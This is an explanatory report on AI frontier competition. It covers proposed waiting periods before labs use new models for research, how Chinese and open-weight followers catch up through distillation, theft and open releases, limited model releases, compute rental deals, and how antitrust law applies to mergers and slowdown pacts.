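Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would slow the loop directly. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei is not worried about jobs that labs have used AI for in the past several years, such as writing code to filter data. The law is meant to prevent models from building their own successors without people understanding or taking part in the work.

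During the wait, research would continue with the previous model. The labour in the equation would therefore depend on how good software was two months ago, while the difficulty of finding ideas would still depend on how good it is today. The next table shows how a 60-day wait would affect two labs three months apart, with λ at 0.3, if progress is otherwise steady and the wait applies to every improvement.

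| Software doubles every | With a 60-day wait | Leader's advantage without the wait | Leader's advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.4 months | 1.19 times | 1.18 times |
| 1 month | 1.4 months | 8 times | about 4.6 times |
| 11 days | 21 days | about 256 times | about 21 times |

The wait has almost no effect while progress is slow but a large effect when it is fast, because AI researchers then improve more in two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to the control rods that limit a nuclear reaction. If every lab obeyed the rule, the follower would stay three months behind, but the leader's advantage during those months would be much smaller.

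A 60- to 90-day wait before researchers can use a new AI model would delay major AI milestones by only a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of such a wait if it began in January 2027. The median delay is about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock, using the same group's latest forecasting model, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can still use an AI model that is only slightly worse than the new one.

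A stricter rule could also stop developers from training the next model during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) advises against this because researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, and the developer would apply them all at once when training resumed. Developers would also have a reason to submit fewer versions of a model for testing. annawang suggests starting the wait when a developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, so that the developer can't backdate it.

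Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei said it could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the wait hopelessly inadequate, since it would total 84 days if there were six more generations of Claude before AI became extremely capable. Others had already questioned Anthropic's sincerity. When the company raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that Amodei probably wanted to keep going at full speed.

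A wait that binds only the leader would reduce its advantage in the models it uses for research. If a lab three months ahead waited 60 days, its research models would be only about a month ahead of its follower's. With a 14-day wait, they would be about two and a half months ahead. An American law would bind all American labs equally but not Chinese developers, who were about seven months behind in June. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

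## How fast do followers catch up, and could leaders stop them?

Since 2023, Chinese developers have been on average about seven months behind the American frontier, with far less compute. They and other followers can wait for training to get cheaper, copy published methods, hire people from the leading labs, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Leaders could make catching up harder, and might roughly double the lag if they completely cut off followers' access to their best models. But a leader that withholds a model gives up revenue, and followers can use whichever strong models are still on sale.

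### Six ways to catch up

Falling training costs help every follower, even one that learns nothing directly from the leader. At the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, matching today's best model will cost an eighth as much in two years. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

Published research saves a follower from repeating failed experiments, and sometimes a product launch alone shows rivals what to try. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came fairly close to its performance within seven months, knowing little more than the outline of its design. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, several other developers had their own within months.

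Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including what their old lab tried without success. But they move from followers to leaders as well as from leaders to followers, and the richest labs can pay the most. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

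A model trained on another model's output usually performs worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. After training on R1's output, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

An open-weight release gives competitors a finished model to build on. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that such releases help Chinese labs stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. Prominent US developers also now build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

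Finally, a follower can steal a leader's model or methods. Someone who copied a model's parameters could use the whole model immediately, given enough chips to run it, and stolen methods would also help with later models. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

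| Channel | What the follower gains | Must the leader's model be on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling training costs | The same performance for less compute | No |
| Published research | Methods that work | No, but a launch shows what is possible |
| Staff who change employers | Unpublished know-how | No |
| Distillation | Examples of good answers | Yes, or the follower needs access through a customer |
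| Open-weight releases | A finished model | No, the developer gives it away |
| Theft | Parameters or secret methods | No |

### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI has measured how far followers lag in general ability and in hacking. Two government bodies have run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

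| Comparison | Tester | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | CAISI | June 2026 | about 6 months |
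| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure comes from a test that favors open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which it could plausibly have matched the world's best model. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted a match if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress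 at the recent pace.

Epoch AI used a stricter test for Chinese models, which had to come within 1 point of the older American model. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lags for Chinese and open-weight models should be similar. They differ partly because of the stricter test and partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024.

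In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a gap in months can be measured in two directions. The backward-looking gap is the time since a leader first released a better model than the follower's new one, and the forward-looking gap is the time a follower takes to match a leader's model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out in April 2026. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, so the backward-looking gap was five months. The forward-looking gap was more than eight months, the age of GPT-5, which K2.6 narrowly beat. The two figures differ because the frontier barely moved between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The forward-looking gap is more useful to a company or government that wants to know how long rivals will take to match a new model.

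### Why the real gap may be larger

Open-weight models do worse when a benchmark's questions are private, probably because their developers tune more heavily to public tests. Distillation may add to the problem. In April 2026 the White House argued that distilled models can look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks without matching its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

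Whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 has caught up with the best American models depends on the test. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a public ranking for front-end coding, and had nearly erased the American lead. Days later, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

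Followers may also be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 narrow hacking tasks. On the simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network attack result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

Benchmark comparisons also leave out models that nobody outside the lab can test. If a leader keeps a model for three months before releasing it, a follower four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the leader.

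In a competitive market, though, lower prices can make up for some of a follower's lag. AISI estimated that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A customer who does not need the best model may prefer a cheaper one, which limits what a leader can charge.

### The dispute over distillation

Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

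On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies accuse DeepSeek of running organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. They also say the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous leaves out the cost of distilled data. If they are right, DeepSeek is a weaker example of how cheaply a newcomer can reach the frontier by itself.

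The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reports. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

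Both governments have a point. Distillation is widespread and not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and using fraudulent accounts to evade those restrictions is harder to defend as normal practice.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

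### How much of the catching up could distillation explain?

Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. Passing R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models took only about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $160,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. But distillation is not enough on its own, because models also learn to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and a follower has to pay for that training itself.

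Epoch doubts that the saving could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, which is roughly what many Chinese developers face. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A rough calculation shows what such a shortage means in months. Effective compute is the amount of compute adjusted for how efficiently a developer uses it. If every developer's effective compute grows at the same rate, then:

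**lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)**

If compute triples every year and better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, effective compute grows about 8.5-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is then 13 months behind. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a third, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold and the lag to about seven months.

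That equals the average Chinese lag, though partly by luck, because the inputs are rough and the measured average includes 2023 and most of 2024, before the alleged campaigns began. Still, the calculation suggests that distillation could halve the lag, and that without it Chinese developers would keep following about a year behind.

The timing does not settle the argument either. The alleged campaigns began in late 2024, when developers everywhere were trying to reproduce o1. The agencies say Chinese companies have since extracted billions of tokens from American models. The average open-weight lag has grown slightly over that period, but distillation may have kept followers from falling further behind as the leaders bought more chips.

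### What leaders can do about it

A leader can make its model's responses less useful to copiers by hiding the model's reasoning. A full record of how a model solved a problem teaches a student model more than the answer alone. OpenAI chose not to show o1's full reasoning at launch, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Followers have found ways around this. The Next Web describes prompts that get a model to answer first and then make up steps that could have led to that answer, which can expose some of the hidden reasoning.

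Leaders can also close suspicious accounts and refuse customers in certain countries. The advisory alleges that the Chinese companies got past such controls by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that remove identifying details, and by switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked the first.

The agencies suggest that providers share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that some ordinary customers would get worse answers and never know. Even a good detector could make many such mistakes. If one account in a thousand is distilling, a detector that catches 90% of distillers but also flags 1% of honest accounts would flag about 11 honest accounts for every distiller it catches.

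Better security protects against theft, but it does little to stop researchers from leaving and taking what they know with them. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a lab there has to keep its researchers by paying them well or giving them work they want to do. It can sue former employees who take trade secrets, but they will still remember which experiments failed.

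A leader also cannot stop its rivals from giving their models away, though the rivals may choose to stop. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has retreated from its commitment to openness. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. If more followers hold back their models, they will learn less from one another.

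### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

The surest way to prevent distillation is to keep a model off the market. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected partners first so that they could find and fix bugs before the public got access (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Early users included Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. Amazon and Apple also develop AI models, so the limits kept out unknown customers but not every possible competitor.

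The limited release probably helped as a security measure. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI takes the increase as a sign that AI is finding flaws in large numbers.

Withholding Mythos Preview kept that model from Z.ai but did much less to keep similar abilities from followers, because Anthropic could not control access to a competitor's model of comparable strength. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, and AISI found that both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. According to the September advisory, Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

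By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of the range AISI found in the summer. The two organisations used different tests, and GPT-5.5 had been available for months, so the difference shouldn't be credited to Anthropic's restrictions.

The restrictions do not seem to have hurt Anthropic's business much. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, although most customers could not use its strongest model for much of that time. Anthropic could still sell competitive versions of Claude Opus, and in June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards while limiting Mythos 5 to selected users.

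### What a leader gives up by withholding

Withholding a new model costs a developer more when rivals are close. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, withholding it for three months would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion in sales. That is about a third of what the company may spend on research compute in a quarter, if research takes half of its compute budget. If a competitor released an equally good model in the meantime, Anthropic would also lose existing customers, and some might not come back.

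The leader also loses feedback, though this probably matters less than the lost revenue. Under the rules it announced in 2025, Anthropic could not train on its business customers' work anyway. But customers find faults that internal testers miss, and their spending shows which abilities are worth improving. Selected partners can supply some of this information and pay for access, and there are few enough accounts for the leader to watch closely.

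In return, the leader gets a longer lead over anyone who depends on distillation. If a follower needs three months to collect data and train a model, and the leader waits three months before selling its own, the follower starts three months later. The extra time is worth more if the leader can use the model for its own research meanwhile. The delay would barely affect a follower that relies on its own methods.

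OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could slow distillation more effectively if they all withheld their best models. But each would have a reason to release first, to win customers from the other two. An agreement among competitors to keep products off the market could also violate American antitrust law. Government limits on release could slow distillation legally if they applied to every leader at once.

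## Can a leader buy its rivals or cut off their supplies?

A leader that can't stop its rivals from catching up could try to buy them or deprive them of chips, cloud capacity and money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still separate companies in December 2026, and a merger of any two would be expensive and hard to defend under American law. Companies have mostly bought weaker labs and start-ups. Control of supplies is a more realistic danger, because the strongest labs rent much of their compute from companies that compete with them. But those companies also benefit from having several labs as customers.

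### Why one monopolist earns more than two rivals

Two competitors hold down each other's prices. If they merge, the new company can charge more, and it usually earns more than the two did together. Suppose a monopoly would earn 100 and each of two rivals earns 40. If the leader buys its rival, its profit rises by 60. The rival is worth 40 to its owners, so any price between 40 and 60 leaves both sides better off.

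A third company changes this. In the simplest version of Cournot's model, firms have equal costs and demand falls steadily as the price rises. On a scale where a monopoly earns 100, each of n firms then earns:

**profit per firm = 400/(n + 1)²**

Each firm earns about 44 in a market of two and 25 in a market of three. If one of three firms buys another, the merged company earns about 44, which is less than the 50 the two firms earned separately. The third firm's earnings rise from 25 to about 44 without it paying anything. The economists Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds described this problem in their 1983 paper *Losses from Horizontal Merger*.

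The leader could try to buy both rivals, since a monopoly earns 100 and the three firms earn 75 in total. But each rival knows it would earn about 44 if only the other sold. If both hold out for that much, the leader pays about 89 and keeps about 11, less than the 25 it earned before.

Savings on research could still make a merger profitable. The formula leaves out fixed costs, and a merged developer could run one research programme instead of two. In the three-firm example, a merger of two firms is profitable if this saves more than 6. Frontier research is so expensive that these savings may be a better commercial reason to merge than higher prices. But a developer that cut its experiments too far could fall behind its remaining rival.

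The purchase price is another obstacle. Investors value the leading developers at close to a trillion dollars each. Anthropic's cash and available credit would cover about a seventh of that, so it would have to pay mostly in its own shares. The rival's owners would then have to agree with Anthropic on what both companies are worth. Owners who think their lab may win the whole market will want a share of the monopoly profit, and won't accept a price that assumes their lab will finish second.

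### Have any leading developers tried to merge?

At least two attempts to combine leading labs have become public. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board then discussed a merger with Anthropic, according to later testimony by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The talks failed and Altman returned within days. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, which included xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit organisation that controlled OpenAI. The board rejected the offer.

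The first case came from a crisis inside OpenAI and the second from a trailing competitor that was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, so neither looks much like a leader buying its closest rival for the monopoly profit. A crisis may be more likely than the prospect of monopoly profit to lead to a merger, since it can make owners or directors willing to give up a company they would otherwise keep.

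### The takeovers so far

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, forming a company worth $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Elon Musk already ran both companies. The merger gave xAI, which trailed the leading labs, a richer owner without removing a competitor.

SpaceX bought Cursor, whose coding tool runs on Cursor's own model or on those of the leading labs. The original agreement let SpaceX either buy the company for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee to walk away. The full price was about 30 times Cursor's annual revenue of about $2 billion.

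IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* classifies SpaceX's purchase of Cursor as mainly vertical, meaning it joined companies at different stages of production. SpaceX had data centres and models, while Cursor had customers and a good product. They also competed a little, because SpaceX's xAI had its own coding model. IPWatchdog expected the purchase to help competition, since both companies' models were behind the leading ones and the two might build a stronger model together.

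Ahuja, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, wanted the courts to block the purchase. It would leave only five good coding agents, by Ahuja's count, and make it easier for their owners to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Several of these owners already charge $20, $100 and $200 a month for subscription tiers. Ahuja also argued that SpaceX had enough money and talent to improve its own agent.

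Ahuja's argument is more convincing about the price of coding tools than about dominance at the frontier. A trailing lab that buys a popular product may become a more serious rival to Anthropic. However, SpaceX could use Cursor to steer programmers towards Grok, which would take some customers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Large companies have often licensed a start-up's technology and hired its best staff instead of buying the company outright. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024. That June, Amazon hired the chief executive and part of the staff of Adept, which was developing AI agents, and licensed some of its technology. In August, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders had worked at Google.

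Google later used the same method to get ahead of OpenAI. Ahuja recounts that OpenAI tried to buy the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf in 2025. Google then hired Windsurf's founders and licensed its technology for $2.4 billion, and the makers of the coding agent Devin took over the rest.

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's chip designs and hired its founder in a larger deal, reportedly worth about $20 billion. Groq's chips are designed to run finished models, so it was a direct rival to Nvidia, though in chips rather than in AI models.

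| Deal | Form | What kind of combination was it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | Licence and staff | A large company absorbed a weak lab |
| Amazon and Adept, 2024 | Licence and staff | A large company absorbed a weak lab |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | Licence and staff | A leading lab absorbed a weaker one |
| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | Licence and staff | Supplier and customer, with some rivalry |
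| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | Licence and staff | Direct rivals in chips |
| SpaceX and xAI, 2026 | Full merger | A rich owner absorbed a trailing lab |
| SpaceX and Cursor, 2026 | Full purchase | Supplier and customer, with some rivalry |

None of these deals joined two of the top three developers, but they have left fewer companies below the leaders. This matters because a small follower can become a leader, as Anthropic did. Inflection and Adept might never have caught up, but they had little chance after losing their founders.

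### How SpaceX came to supply Anthropic

SpaceX owns two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which xAI used to train Grok. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent capacity in both to Anthropic. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

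SpaceX had capacity to spare because Colossus 1 did not work well for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays between Colossus 1 and its other data centres. xAI moved its training to Colossus 2, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. xAI's pretraining team had also shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year.

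Anthropic seems to have paid a high price. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so if the $1.25 billion a month had bought nothing else, each would have cost $5.70 an hour, nearly twice the $3 assumed earlier for a training run. The true figure is lower because the deal also covered part of Colossus 2.

The arrangement has grown since. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives the contract a maximum value of $84.5 billion. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX completes Anthropic's order in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure between July and September.

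Google rents from SpaceX as well, even though it owns more AI chips than any other company. SpaceX now earns more than half its money from Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Faisal writes that Musk told staff a company that can't cover the cost of its chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them to others.

The rental strengthens the leader in the short run, because chips that could have trained Grok now serve Anthropic's customers and researchers. But it also funds a rival. With Google's payments of about $800 million a month, SpaceX would take in around $47 billion a year, close to OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026. SpaceX could spend whatever is left after its costs on better models.

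### Would a supplier cut off a rival?

SpaceX could give Anthropic three months' notice and take its chips back. Musk called the rental a short-term arrangement and said SpaceX might reclaim the capacity, 虎嗅网 reports. Whether it would pay to do so depends on how much business SpaceX's own lab would gain:

**gain from cutting off a rival = sales the rival loses × share the supplier's lab wins − rent the supplier gives up**

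If losing the data centres cost Anthropic $20 billion in sales a year and xAI won 5% of those sales, SpaceX would gain $1 billion and give up $37 billion in rent. Most of the lost customers would go to OpenAI and Google.

A shortage of compute makes the threat more credible, since SpaceX could rent the chips to somebody else. If the next customer paid 10% less, SpaceX would give up only $3.7 billion. That is still more than xAI would gain, but a supplier whose own lab could win 30% of the sales would gain $6 billion. So a supplier with a strong lab of its own, such as Google, has more reason to cut off a rival than one with a weak lab. (The example counts revenue and ignores the cost of serving the new customers.)

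Developers have already cut off competitors in smaller ways. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. It also blocked xAI, which had been training a coding model on Claude's output, but xAI's engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary until at least mid-May 2026, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's data centre that same month.

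Customers may leave before a supplier can cut them off. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several labs, and hired its chief executive. OpenAI and Google then moved their work elsewhere. Training data has many suppliers, however, so a lab can replace one more easily than it could replace a large data centre.

### Why cloud companies back several labs

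Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These cloud companies have also invested in the two developers. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

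These deals make labs dependent on the cloud companies that invest in them. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American agencies that enforce competition law, reported in January 2025 on the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information. A lab may also spend much of an investment on the investor's own cloud, which returns some of the money to the investor.

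A cloud company has good reasons to keep several labs in business. If it sells to three strong labs, it can fill its data centres even when one of them loses customers. If only one lab survived, that lab could demand lower prices or build its own data centres. A stake in a rival also reduces the gain from hurting it. With a 14% stake in Anthropic, Google would lose 14 cents for every dollar of profit its own models took from Anthropic. That is a small deterrent, and the risk of losing the money Anthropic pays for Google's cloud is probably a larger one.

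Nvidia also benefits from having many customers, particularly those that don't design their own chips. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes how SpaceX rents compute to Reflection AI, a smaller developer, for $150 million a month. Nvidia has invested in Reflection and sells chips to SpaceX.

Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by using chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. None of them can stop its work completely, though losing one would be painful while compute is scarce. Cloud companies have an interest in there being several labs, which protects against a single dominant lab but does less to stop a few cloud companies from gaining power over all the labs.

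### What merger law can stop

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, prohibits purchases that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Companies must report large deals in advance, and the FTC or the Justice Department can ask a court to block them.

In principle, US antitrust agencies could easily challenge a merger of two leading labs. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and brings it above 1,800. In Marshall's survey of AI agent platforms, OpenAI has a 33% share and Anthropic has 11%, so merging them would add 726 points (2 × 33 × 11) and bring the index to at least 2,500. Anthropic's share is unusually small in this survey, and the increase would be larger by most other measures.

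Vertical deals usually get a milder review, though the agencies have stopped some. The FTC sued in December 2021 to prevent Nvidia from buying Arm, because Nvidia could have restricted access to chip designs that its competitors needed. Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. IPWatchdog suggests that this experience may explain why Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid merger review.

Deals to license a company's technology and hire its staff exploit a gap in the law, which covers purchases of shares and assets but barely addresses hiring. Regulators can still examine these deals. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Justice Department has been investigating whether Google structured its Character.AI deal to escape review. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it. Such a deal would be harder to do with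 a leading lab, since the buyer would have to persuade thousands of well-paid employees to move together and still wouldn't own the lab's chips or contracts.

A leading lab could also legally buy a rival that was about to fail. American law allows an otherwise illegal purchase when the target cannot pay its debts, cannot reorganise in bankruptcy, and has looked for a less harmful buyer without finding one. Anthropic or OpenAI could reach this point if demand were too low to cover the computing power they have committed to buy. Even then, Amazon or Microsoft might be a less harmful buyer than another leading lab.

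Judges may hesitate as well. The FTC recently failed to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The law firm WSGR says courts have become more aware of how suddenly technology can disrupt a strong company, which may make them cautious about predictions of harm. The Justice Department's 2020 complaint against Google over internet search did not mention AI, but the court's opinion four years later had a section on it. Two merging labs could use this argument effectively by pointing out how often the best model has changed.

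Enforcement also depends on the White House. A Supreme Court decision made the FTC as beholden to the president as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A president who wanted a merger could probably stop both agencies from opposing it. State attorneys general, private parties and foreign authorities could still try to block it.

### An agreement to slow down

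Competitors can also reduce competition without merging, by agreeing on how fast to improve their products. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked the US government to mediate or at least enable cooperation on safety, and wrote that some conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law, and that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

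On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. Their complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no internal documents. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

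Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the consumers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Each company could lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even if it hoped the others would follow, and publicly supporting an idea may not amount to a commitment. The companies may also ask the government for a law that slows everyone. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to that.

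AI developers that agree to delay releasing models might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds, even if they all sincerely fear a catastrophe. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional association that had barred engineers from competing on price because, it argued, cheap engineering could be dangerous. The court ruled that companies can't defend an agreement to limit competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

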